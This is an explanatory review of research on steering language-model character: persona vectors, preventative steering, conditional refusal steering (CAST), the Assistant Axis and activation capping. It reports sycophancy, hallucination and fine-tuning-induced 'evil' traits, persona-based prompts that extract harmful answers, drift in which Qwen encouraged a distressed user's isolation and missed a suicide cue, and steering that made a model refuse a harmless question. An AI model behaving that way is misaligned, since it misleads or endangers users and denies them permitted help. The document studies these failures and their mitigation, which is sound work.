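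The cold prompt had a large effect over the first 33 turns. It lowered the score for empathic language by 2.6 to 3.2 points and the score for human-likeness by 2.5 to 2.7, compared with the same model's default replies. All three models then became warmer. The average gap between cold and default replies on these two qualities shrank from 2.71 to 1.96 points on DeepSeek, from 2.97 to 2.51 on Gemini and from 2.61 to 2.12 on GPT-4o mini.

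Reani and colleagues call this "affective default lock-in": users can't reliably opt out of a warm style. But 72% to 85% of the original gap between the cold and default replies remained late in the conversations. Some of the narrowing also came from the default replies. On DeepSeek, the fitted trend shows the gap narrowing by 1.15 points over 100 turns while the cold replies warmed by only 0.82, which implies that the default replies cooled by about a third of a point. Sarcasm faded far more on DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, which lost more than half of it, while Gemini kept nearly all.

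The cold manner faded most in conversations about mental health, where the gap with default replies narrowed by 1.29 points over 100 turns. It narrowed by 0.92 in medicine and by about 0.6 in both finance and entertainment. A user describing distress presumably gives the model more occasions for sympathy than one asking about bonds. Default replies may also be warmest in mental health, which would have made the gap larger to begin with. An operator who wants emotional distance in a medical or mental health service can't assume that finance results will carry over.

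The scoring method leaves some doubt about the size of these changes. The researchers showed the judge three replies that people had already rated, chosen to match the persona, domain and stage of the conversation. They had only 36 rated replies, one for each combination, and the selection was fixed, so every late, cold reply about mental health was scored beside the same three examples. If people had happened to rate those examples as warm, the judge might have scored all the late replies as warmer too. Rescoring the replies with examples chosen regardless of stage would show how much this matters. The scripted users also couldn't react to the tone, whereas a real person might stop confiding in a machine that answered coldly.

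A separate experiment makes it more likely that the fading is real. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the personas of fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost their assigned personalities and came to resemble the same models without a persona. Every conversation was short enough for the model to process at once, so it could still read the persona instruction. The characters faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as recipes or travel plans, than when they interviewed the character about itself.

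At the start of a conversation, models with a persona followed general instructions less well than models without one. In the interview conversations, their answers to such instructions improved as the persona faded, until they were about as good as those of models without a persona.

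## Persona vectors: changing character inside the network

Reani and colleagues found that a cold manner set by a system prompt weakens over a hundred turns. Someone who can run the model on their own hardware can use a steering vector instead of a prompt. The best-known steering vector for character is the persona vector, which targets a trait such as sycophancy or humour. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes the method, which Runjin Chen and colleagues developed through the company's fellowship programme.

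### From a description to a direction

The method starts with a trait's name and a short description. From these, a language model writes pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other discouraging it, along with questions likely to bring the trait out. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes five pairs of prompts and 20 questions. The model under study answers every question under all ten prompts, giving 200 replies, and a judging model then removes the failures. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, followed the same procedure and kept only replies that scored at least 50 out of 100 both for doing what the prompt asked and for coherence.

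While the model writes, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). The researchers choose one layer and average these lists over all the tokens in a reply, then over all the replies that show the trait. They do the same for the opposite replies and subtract the second average from the first to get the persona vector, v. Both sets of replies answer the same questions, so the subject matter largely cancels out, leaving the trait and anything that tends to accompany it. For example, if the humorous replies are also vaguer, the humour vector will contain some vagueness.

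To steer the model, the operator adds a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer as the model writes each token:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the steering strength. Suppose the model's state is just two numbers, which average (2, 1) over replies with the trait and (0, 1) over the opposite replies. Then v = (2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0). If the state at some token is (1, 3) and α is 0.5, steering adds (1, 0), and the state becomes (2, 3). The second number stays at 3 because its average is the same in both sets of replies. With α = −0.5, steering would subtract (1, 0) instead, and the state would become (0, 3).

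If v keeps its original length, α = 1 moves the state by the whole average gap between the trait and its opposite. Setting α = 2 moves it by twice that gap, which can take it well beyond anything in the replies that produced the vector.

Anthropic's researchers concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Adding the sycophancy vector made the model flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector made it invent facts, so the vectors influence the traits rather than just correlating with them.

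### Measuring a trait without changing it

The same vector can also be used to measure the trait. The usual measure is the projection, which *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) computes by averaging the activations over a reply, multiplying each number in the average by the matching number in v, and adding the products. In the example, the state (1, 3) scores 1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 2, halfway between the average opposite reply (0) and the average reply with the trait (4).

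Anthropic found that this reading can predict whether a reply will show a trait before the model starts writing. The researchers gave models system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and the projection rose when the model was about to show the trait. A provider could use the projection to warn a user that the coming answer may be flattery. Lu and colleagues suggest a similar live measure of whether a model is drifting from its default assistant persona.

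Developers can also use persona vectors to score training data. Anthropic's researchers scored samples from a large collection of real chatbot conversations, then trained separate models on the highest-scoring, lowest-scoring and random samples. The samples that scored highest for sycophancy produced the most sycophantic models. Some of these samples, such as requests for romantic role-play, looked harmless to people and to a judging model. Unlike OpenAI's word filter for goblins, this method could in principle catch a mannerism that has no characteristic word, provided the developer had extracted a vector for it.

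### Steering after training and during it

Anthropic's researchers mainly wanted to control what a model picks up during fine-tuning. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on data that instilled bad traits. Even data containing only wrong answers to maths problems made the models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. The researchers first tried subtracting the relevant vector as the fine-tuned models generated text. This reduced the bad traits but could also lower the models' scores on the knowledge test MMLU.

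Their alternative, preventative steering, adds the vector for the bad trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Training changes the weights only to bring the model's output closer to the examples, so if the added vector already makes the model more sycophantic, the weights need to change less in that direction. Once the vector is removed, the model should behave much as it did before. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine and reports little or no loss on MMLU.

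Chen and Andy Arditi measured the difference in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, which raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%. As they had predicted, this also made the model hallucinate more. They reasoned that the model can't tell a new fact from an invented one, since neither appeared in its earlier training. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training returned hallucination to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% and MMLU scores dropped substantially. Preventative steering reduced hallucination just as much while keeping accuracy at 79% and leaving MMLU scores intact.

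Some of the lost accuracy may be specific to steering against hallucination. If learning new facts makes a model more likely to state unfamiliar things, steering against that tendency will also suppress the new facts. Steering against humour might reduce accuracy less. The drop on MMLU is harder to explain this way, because those questions cover things the model had already learned.

Preventative steering can change a model's other behavior even when its MMLU score barely changes. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the method at a range of strengths on three models. For each model and trait, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across the range. Even at the highest strength, models trained on hallucination data scored at least 70 out of 100 for hallucination. The same models' responses to harmful requests changed far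 more. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of successful attacks fell from 72.3% to 4.4%.

That change was an improvement, and it may mostly have reversed damage that the hallucination data did to the model's refusals. But it was not the purpose of the steering, and with the sycophancy vector, successful attacks on Llama rose slightly, from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes could be noise. Tang and colleagues also steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain why Tang's team removed less of the trait.

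### Worse answers in both directions

Wu and Henriksson used persona vectors to add character instead of removing faults. They had three models answer ten school exam questions in science and English, with the marking scheme in the prompt. They steered each model towards seven traits (evil, apathetic, hallucinating, humorous, impolite, optimistic and sycophantic) and towards their opposites, at a strength of 2 or −2. GPT-5.2 marked the answers, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 1.

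Steering towards the traits shifted the average mark by 0.172 on Qwen3-4B and by 0.021 on Qwen3-32B. On a question worth three marks, that is about half a mark for the smaller model and almost nothing for the larger one. None of the effects on the larger model was statistically significant. Steering towards humour lowered the smaller model's marks the most, by 0.420. But size alone doesn't protect a model, because the evil vector lowered marks by 0.443 on gpt-oss-20b, which is five times as large as Qwen3-4B.

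On Qwen3-4B, all seven opposites lowered the marks too, and "serious" and "factual" were among the most damaging. Exam answers need a serious, factual manner, which the unsteered model presumably already had. The strength of the steering may explain why these vectors still lowered the marks. In the two-number example, a model that already wrote like the opposite replies would have a first number of 0. Steering it at −2 would take that number to −4, although the replies behind the vector averaged 0 and 2. Wu and Henriksson similarly conclude that the vectors often disrupted the models' output instead of controlling its style. The steered answers contained invented evidence, contradictions and leftover planning notes. A lower strength might have avoided this, but they tested only one. An operator who wants a flat, factual assistant therefore can't assume that a vector for "factual" will make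 it more accurate.

The harm also depended on the subject. On Qwen3-4B, the average shift was 0.261 for English and 0.070 for science. A change of character can affect more of an essay on censorship, where the model chooses its own argument and evidence, than of an answer about how substances cross a cell membrane, where only a short list of points is acceptable.

Steering the character of models used as markers also changed the marks they gave. Models steered towards evil or impoliteness marked more harshly, and those steered towards good or optimism marked more leniently. The Qwen models' average marks moved by no more than 0.03, but gpt-oss-20b gave 0.233 more when steered away from evil. A student marked by the steered gpt-oss-20b would get a higher mark for the same work, as well as any kinder wording.

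### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Other results suggest that steering vectors cause almost no loss of capability. *Memory Inception* (2026) compares a prompt with a vector built from the same kind of contrast, across six styles on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Without steering, the model scored 97.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 76.8% on MMLU.

| Style | GSM8K, prompt | GSM8K, vector | MMLU, prompt | MMLU, vector |
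|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 96.0% | 97.0% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Formal | 96.0% | 97.0% | 71.8% | 76.8% |
| Direct | 95.0% | 97.5% | 78.4% | 76.8% |
| Careful | 94.5% | 95.5% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Curt | 91.0% | 95.5% | 77.6% | 76.8% |
| Anxious | 93.5% | 96.5% | 70.6% | 76.8% |

The vectors usually did less harm than the prompts. A curt prompt lowered the maths score by six points, perhaps because it shortened the model's working, while the curt vector lowered it by 1.5. But these scores don't measure how curt each method made the model, so the vector may have done less harm because it changed the style less. Five of the six vectors also left the MMLU score at exactly 76.8%, which is suspicious. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, a vector has almost no text to influence.

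Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six traits. For every trait except hallucination, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even when the steering was strong enough to make the models' ordinary replies fall apart completely. Perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, wasn't a reliable sign of the breakdown either. The replies deteriorated sooner when the researchers pushed a model towards an extreme character than towards a neutral manner, though pushing too hard towards neutral also harmed them.

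Less dramatic changes can also escape notice. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards behaviours that have little to do with style, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. A judging model compared the steered and unsteered texts on 15 qualities, including formality, ambiguity and use of evidence. Of 495 tests, each covering one quality on one model and one dataset, 424 (86%) showed a significant change. Steered texts were more ambiguous in 94% of the relevant tests and more contradictory in 91%. They contained less evidence for their claims in 49% and more in 33%, so an operator would have to check each vector separately.

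Adarsh and colleagues tried to repair the changes with a second vector for the affected quality, much as Cho and colleagues had tried to restore professionalism to friendly replies. The second vector returned the quality to its original level in 78% of cases, and in about 93% of those the model still preferred the intended behaviour. The success rate was 96% for removing depth of reasoning that the steering had added, but 63% for restoring depth that it had taken away. The researchers raised the strength of the second vector step by step and stopped as soon as it worked, so an operator who had to choose one strength in advance would probably succeed less often. They also read 484 of the repaired texts and found 26% defective, usually because of repetition.

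### The attention heads that carry a persona

Izawa and colleagues suspected that persona vectors do damage because researchers add them in the wrong place. In each layer of a language model, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and another component then processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which the next layer reads. Researchers normally add a persona vector to the residual stream, which also carries facts, places and everything else the model needs for its reply.

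They extracted a persona vector before and after each component to find where character enters the total. The vector's direction changed sharply at one attention layer, the 20th in Qwen and the 14th in Llama, and then stayed almost constant. The same three heads in that layer contributed most for all six traits.

The researchers then prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and switched off the strongest heads, starting with those three and continuing in two other layers. The persona faded quickly, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Switching off random heads had no such effect. Prompts and vectors therefore seem to change character partly through the same components.

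Steering only the three heads also did less harm. The researchers compared the average trait score each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 out of 100 or higher. For humour on Qwen, the usual method reached 17.8 and steering the three heads reached 60.7. Across six traits, each strengthened and suppressed, steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

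The researchers call these components Style Modulation Heads and say they have little effect on factual content. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that steering the heads was also the best way to make Qwen hallucinate, since hallucinations are errors of content. The heads seem to carry character as a whole, including both a way of talking and a tendency to invent things. They may also be harder to isolate in the assistants most people use, because the researchers found such heads spread over several layers in two larger models.

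### Which targets suit a vector

Bas and Novak's scores for steering Llama 3.1 8B differed widely between kinds of behaviour, which the averages don't show. The table gives their scores out of 100 for how clearly the replies showed the target behaviour.

| Target | Vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
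| Archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge. A convincing imitation of Marie Curie has to mention radium at the right moment, and pushing every token in the same direction doesn't make that happen. This fits the lopsided result for public figures, but their own tests at different strengths complicate it, because archetypes reached higher peak scores than personality traits did. The trait scores also don't measure whether a reply answers the question, and coherence averaged 49.3 across all steering trials, compared with about 88 with prompts. They also found that the gap between the positive and negative examples used to build a vector did not predict how well it would work (the correlation was −0.045), so an operator has to try each vector.

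A vector that works in one language may do more harm in another. Yang and colleagues built vectors from English examples, used them to steer Gemma 2 2B, and scored the replies on scales from 0 to 2. When they computed the vectors as a simple difference of averages, as persona vectors are, the intended effect was about as strong in four other languages as in English. But the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. With the better of their prompting methods, these losses were at most 0.20.

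One reason vectors have worse side effects than prompts may be that they push equally hard on every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured a prompt's effect by running the same reply through a model with and without the instruction and subtracting the activations. The prompt changed some tokens strongly and others barely. They therefore trained a small function to imitate the prompt by setting the steering strength for each token from the model's activations. This method compared favourably with prompting on two of three benchmarks, including one for persona traits. Yang and colleagues tested a version of it for a wider range of side effects and found that it expressed its targets more strongly than prompting but did more damage.

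### Sceptical roles against sycophancy

Changing a model's character can also correct a fault such as sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took vectors for three sceptical roles (Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate) from the library that Lu and colleagues had built for the Assistant Axis. Each vector is the difference between a model's activations in the role and in its default persona, so it was not designed to reduce sycophancy. The researchers compared these vectors with one built for that purpose from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

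They gave Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B philosophical questions in which the user stated an opinion and the model had to choose between two answers. Their main measure was the logarithm of the odds that the model would choose the user's answer. On Qwen it averaged 3.00 before steering, or odds of about 20 to 1. The sceptical roles lowered it by 1.93 on average, to odds of about 3 to 1, and the purpose-built vector lowered it by 1.97. The roles' effect was therefore 98% as large as the purpose-built vector's on Qwen, and it was 68% as large on Gemma.

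The results differ when measured by the share of answers that sided with the user. On Qwen, the purpose-built vector reduced that share by 20.9 percentage points, while the roles reduced it by an average of 13.0 points, 62% as much. On Gemma, the roles reduced it slightly more than the purpose-built vector did, by 9.2 points compared with 8.9. It is therefore unclear which model the roles work better on, but they reduced sycophancy on both.

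A model could score well on this test by disagreeing with everything, so Kelkar and colleagues also gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. Qwen answered all 16 correctly when steered towards the Skeptic or the Judge, including the eight where the user was right. It did equally well with the purpose-built vector and with no steering. With the Devil's Advocate vector, 13 answers were clearly right and three couldn't be judged from the saved text. An earlier abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* claimed the roles were more accurate than the purpose-built vector, but that advantage came from a keyword counter that missed correct answers, and the revised paper withdraws the claim.

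This is encouraging but weak evidence that scepticism does not affect accuracy. Some of the claims were easy, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and a perfect score on 16 claims is compatible with an error rate as high as 17% on similar ones. The researchers ran no broader test of ability, and the AI model that graded the answers was not blinded to which vector had produced each one. On Qwen, ten random vectors of the same strength also lowered the main measure, by 0.76 on average, so some of the effect may come from simply disturbing the model.

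A role's name is a poor predictor of its effect. Vectors for agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper and Collaborator did not reliably make the models more sycophantic. Steering towards the Scientist and the Contrarian reduced sycophancy on Gemma, but reducing it on Qwen required steering away from both roles.

The philosophical questions mostly have no agreed answer, so siding with the user less often doesn't make a model more accurate. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses questions with known answers and counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user challenges it. Purpose-built vectors reduced these reversals most when added to attention heads instead of the residual stream, and the models' accuracy after the challenge remained high.

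## Switching a style on only when a condition is met

Once an operator adds an ordinary steering vector, it changes every token of every reply, including replies where nobody wanted a change. A flat manner might suit a question about drug doses but hurt someone who has just mentioned a death in the family. Steering can also reduce accuracy on questions where the user doesn't care about the manner, as it did in Wu and Henriksson's exam answers.

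*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem with applying a steering vector to every prompt. Adding a refusal vector to a small Qwen model made it refuse a harmful request, as intended, but also a request to name two countries that use the euro. The paper's method, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), adds the vector only when the prompt meets a condition. With CAST, the model still refused the harmful request but answered the question about the euro, though it wrongly gave the European Union as the first country.

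### One vector for the condition, another for the behaviour

CAST needs two vectors. The behaviour vector, v, is an ordinary steering vector. The condition vector, c, comes from a similar comparison, but between two kinds of prompt (harmful and harmless requests, say) instead of two kinds of reply. CAST compares the model's activations h with c and then computes

h′ = h + f × αv

where α is the steering strength, as before, and f is 1 if the prompt passes the test and 0 if it doesn't.

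The test uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their size. CAST computes the cosine similarity between h and the part of h that lies along c. Suppose c is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. If the model's state h is (3, 4), the part along c is (3, 0) and the whole state has length 5. The similarity is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, which is above the threshold, so CAST adds the behaviour vector. If the state is (1, 4.9), the part along c is (1, 0) and the length is again about 5. The similarity is about 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the model replies as it would without steering.

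A state of (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, although it points away from c, because CAST compares the state with its own projection and the sign cancels out. A high score therefore may not mean that the topic is present, and the operator has to learn from examples how to interpret the scores. Lee and colleagues search automatically for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison (above or below) that best separate the two kinds of training prompt. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with eight billion parameters, the search selected layer 7 and steering when the similarity was *below* 0.048.

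Reversing the comparison makes CAST steer only the prompts it previously left alone. An operator could therefore use the same condition vector for "be neutral when the user asks about medicine" and "be neutral unless the user asks about medicine". Operators can also combine conditions, as in "refuse if the prompt contains hate speech or asks for a legal opinion". Lee and colleagues found that rules that add refusals for some topics can interfere with rules that remove them for others.

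*C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on selective refusal that used CAST for comparison, explains that CAST's published code checks the condition only while the model reads the prompt. That result applies to the whole reply. If a user asks a dry question about inheritance tax and the answer moves on to grief, CAST won't detect the change.

### False triggers and misses

Any such test can trigger steering on a reply that should have stayed as it was (a false trigger) or fail to trigger it on a reply that needed it (a miss). Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the vectors. The table shows how often three of their models refused.

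| Model | Harmful prompts, before | Harmful prompts, with CAST | Harmless prompts, before | Harmless prompts, with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

These refusal rates only approximate the test's errors, because a model may refuse without steering or answer despite it. Still, refusals increase only slightly on harmless prompts, and far less than on harmful ones.

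When the condition is rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more errors than correct triggers. If Hermes 2 Pro received 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and the rates in the table held, CAST would add 64 correct refusals and about 139 wrong ones, because it raises the refusal rate by 64 points on harmful messages and by 1.4 points on the other 9,900. Similarly, if an operator wanted a special tone for crisis conversations, and one conversation in a hundred involved a crisis, most of the people who received that tone might not be in a crisis.

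Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In the example with c = (1, 0), a threshold of 0.7 would miss the state (3, 4), and a threshold of 0.1 would catch (1, 4.9) as well. Lee and colleagues chose thresholds that balance the two errors, which makes sense if both are equally bad, but for style they often aren't. An unnecessarily gentle answer about spreadsheets wastes a few seconds, while a curt answer to someone in distress could end the conversation.

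Some conditions are also harder to detect than others. Lee and colleagues made models refuse everything outside one permitted category, and this worked better when that category was hate speech than when it was legal opinions. They think this is because hate speech is less similar in meaning to the other categories. Distress may be hard to detect for the same reason, since people in distress often ask for ordinary things, such as how to word an email to their manager.

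Lee and colleagues measured only refusals. They expect that condition vectors could also control other characteristics of a model's output, including style, and nothing in the formula prevents this. But their success rates may not carry over to tone, because a refusal either happens or doesn't, which makes it easy to count, whereas a reply can be only partly flat.

### Gates that choose how much to steer, and where

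CAST applies its steering vector either at full strength or not at all. A later method, DSAS, trains a small detector and scales the vector by the detector's output, so a borderline case is steered only weakly. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, point out that both methods still change every number in the model's state when they steer. Many of those numbers carry no information about the unwanted behaviour, and others may already have the values the operator wants.

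GAPS adds two filters. The first is fixed in advance and selects only the numbers that reliably differ between examples of the wanted and unwanted behaviour. The second checks each number's current value at every step of writing. Suppose a number averages 4 in toxic text and 1 in ordinary text, with the same spread in both. GAPS steers it when its value is 3, which is more likely to come from toxic text, but leaves it unchanged at 1.5.

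Fereidouni and colleagues gave two small models prompts that tend to bring out toxic language and used an automatic classifier to count toxic continuations.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

For each row, the researchers tried a range of steering strengths and reported the one that gave the least toxicity while keeping damage within fixed limits. Perplexity on Wikipedia sentences could rise by at most 5%, and the model's probability for correct MMLU answers could fall by at most 3%. The best result on Gemma came close to the MMLU limit, with the probability falling from 0.586 to 0.569. The filters therefore let an operator steer harder for the same damage, but they don't eliminate it. Because the researchers picked each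 strength after seeing the scores, results on new prompts would probably be slightly worse.

If steering damages reasoning, a gate limits the damage to messages that meet its condition, but users who send those messages still get worse answers. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, look for the cause of the damage in the attention heads. Each head gives every earlier word a score and turns the scores into shares of attention. With scores of 2 and 0, two words receive 88% and 12%. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the shares unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. Adding 1 to the lower score alone changes the shares to 73% and 27%.

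Luo and colleagues studied vectors that act on this scoring step. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80% of the attention, and steering often moved attention from those tokens to the rest. Preventing all such movement preserved the models' abilities but removed most of the steering effect. They therefore removed only the components of the vector that draw attention away from the important tokens, and only in the attention heads most prone to this shift. This kept over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the loss of ability to between a fifth and a seventh of its original size. Persona vectors usually act on the residual stream instead, so this fix may not work as well for them.

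### The Assistant Axis

CAST decides whether to steer based on what the prompt is about. An operator could instead steer only when the model departs from its usual behavior. This requires a measure of that behavior, which Lu and colleagues built from the 275 roles they used to map the personas of three open models.

Researchers averaged each model's activations over up to 1,200 replies per role, and did the same for its replies as the default assistant. The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average minus the average over all the roles the model fully adopted. It points in a similar direction to the main line of variation among the roles, so a model's position on the axis shows how much it resembles the default assistant.

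Steering a model along the axis changes both its writing style and how it describes itself. Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and then asked where it came from. Without steering, it replied that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style, whatever role they were given.

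Other directions would probably work too. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis from the difference between assistant replies and role-play, and uses it as a measuring scale without claiming that it is unique. The researchers moved a model along this scale by strengthening or weakening single features, which are internal patterns that a separate network learned to pick out. Some of these features were almost inactive while the model acted as the assistant, yet changing them moved it in the same way.

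### What drift looks like

Lu and colleagues used the axis to track models through conversations of up to 15 turns, with three other language models playing the users. The models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept them near that end, while emotional confessions, requests for a particular literary voice and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away.

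The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. This suggests that a model's position depends mainly on what the user has just said, and that drift builds up largely because emotional messages tend to follow one another. A condition that an operator checks at every message is therefore well suited to handling drift.

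In one conversation, a simulated user confided a traumatic experience to Qwen and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen's position on the axis fell, and it began making promises such as "I will be with you forever". It encouraged the user's isolation and missed a possible reference to suicide. In another conversation, it called a user whose family was worried about them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". These replies are warm, and someone might rate them highly at the time.

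Distance from the assistant end doesn't make a reply harmful by itself. When Qwen was given a role and then asked a harmful question, the distance correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Models may drift more during coding than these results imply. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined long coding-agent sessions and found drift across 23 models from ten organisations. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The two results are compatible because Lu and colleagues' conversations ended after 15 turns, while the sessions in *ContextEcho* ran to as many as 1,500 steps. Shortening the session history, as coding tools do when it grows too long, did not reliably reset the models. Inserting a single piece of text as an anchor largely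 restored the assistant's manner, and developers can do this without access to a model's activations.

### Capping the drift

Lu and colleagues' own remedy is activation capping, which leaves the model's activations alone as long as they are far enough towards the assistant end of the axis and otherwise moves them back to a set limit:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, h·v is the model's position along it, and τ is the lower limit. For example, let v be (1, 0) and τ be 2. A state of (3, 4) has position 3, which is above the limit, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. A state of (0.5, 4) has position 0.5, which is 1.5 too low, so capping moves it to (2, 4). Capping adds only enough to bring a state up to the limit, whereas CAST would add its whole vector to any state that passed the test.

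The limit has to separate normal activity from drift. The researchers tried several, and the 25th percentile of their 912,000 sample replies worked best. They note that this is close to the default assistant's average position. If so, much ordinary activity must lie slightly below the limit, and capping will nudge it even when there is no large drift, though the method still intervenes less than constant steering does.

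Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 1,100 prompts that use a persona to extract harmful answers, for example by asking the model to speak as an extremist. Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the study's three models, so a quarter to a third would still work with it.

The researchers checked for lost abilities with tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional understanding. They included the last because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's softer skills. Scores held steady, and a few rose slightly. This is better than most results for constant steering, but the researchers tried many combinations of layers and limits and reported the best. They ranked the combinations by the sum of the changes on all four tests,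 so a gain on one could offset a loss on another.

They also replayed the troubling conversations with capping on. Qwen still offered emotional support to the isolated user but suggested contact with other people, and it responded more cautiously to the user who had theories about AI consciousness. The replays kept the users' messages the same, so they can't show how a person would have reacted to the new replies.

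None of the four tests covers creative writing, where capping seems most likely to do harm. Requests for a distinctive literary voice move a model away from the assistant end, and a user who asks for a bitter, ironic narrator wants that shift. A capped model might write something blander. Capping doesn't prevent role-play altogether, since a capped Qwen still played a broker in inside information while steering the user towards legal alternatives.

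### A character that runs hot and cold

Capping and CAST both test whether a condition is met. In an experiment published in November, *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) studied only the switch, without a test. Chawla and Dhiman tried to create a fictional character who is sometimes warm and sometimes distant, like an unreliable crush, by changing one neuron in Qwen3.5-4B, which has almost 295,000 neurons of that kind.

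To find the neuron, they wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages. In answer to "Can we meet again soon?", the guarded reply said maybe next week and the eager one proposed tomorrow. They ran all 16 replies through the model and ranked the neurons by how much their activity differed between guarded and eager replies. Of the candidates they tested, neuron 7515 in layer 9 worked best. Raising its activity made the character more distant, and lowering it made the character warmer.

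The system prompt described the character as Sam, a 27-year-old texting a friend, and specified no personality. A schedule written in advance set the neuron to cool or warm for each message. Three language models from different companies then rated the replies for distance, from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back), without being told which setting produced them. The table shows the average ratings for three six-turn conversations, each run three times.

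| Turns | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.05 |
| Warm | 1.55 | 1.45 | 1.39 |
| No steering | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.52 |

Cool turns scored an average of 3.3 across the raters, and warm turns 1.5. The switch therefore worked within a conversation, even though the context included the model's earlier replies in the other mood. The raters judged that 18 to 21 of the 24 planned mood changes went in the intended direction, compared with only 7 to 9 when the researchers applied the same schedule to a randomly chosen neuron.

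Warm turns scored 1.6, almost the same as turns without steering. Sam was already friendly, so the neuron switched coldness on and off but added little warmth. The experiment did not test how to recognise when coldness is appropriate, because the schedule did not depend on what the user wrote. An operator would have to combine the switch with a test like CAST's and accept the test's errors.

Chawla and Dhiman tested how steering the neuron affected helpfulness on six ordinary assistant tasks, without the character prompt. At the strength used in the conversations, task-completion ratings fell from 4.06 to 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.09 for a random neuron. The style also changed little, with warmth falling only from 3.28 to 3.06, so a large drop in task completion was unlikely.

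The loss of helpfulness was clearer when the neuron had a strong effect. In character, the unsteered model answered "what is 9 times 6" correctly in all three attempts. With the neuron raised, it answered correctly once and otherwise avoided the question, with replies such as "Who cares about math". At a slightly higher setting, it answered in two attempts out of three. Every number it gave was right, so it could still multiply, but a user who needed the answer would be no better off than if it couldn't. A distant person might well brush off such a question, and the model's evasive replies were part of that manner.

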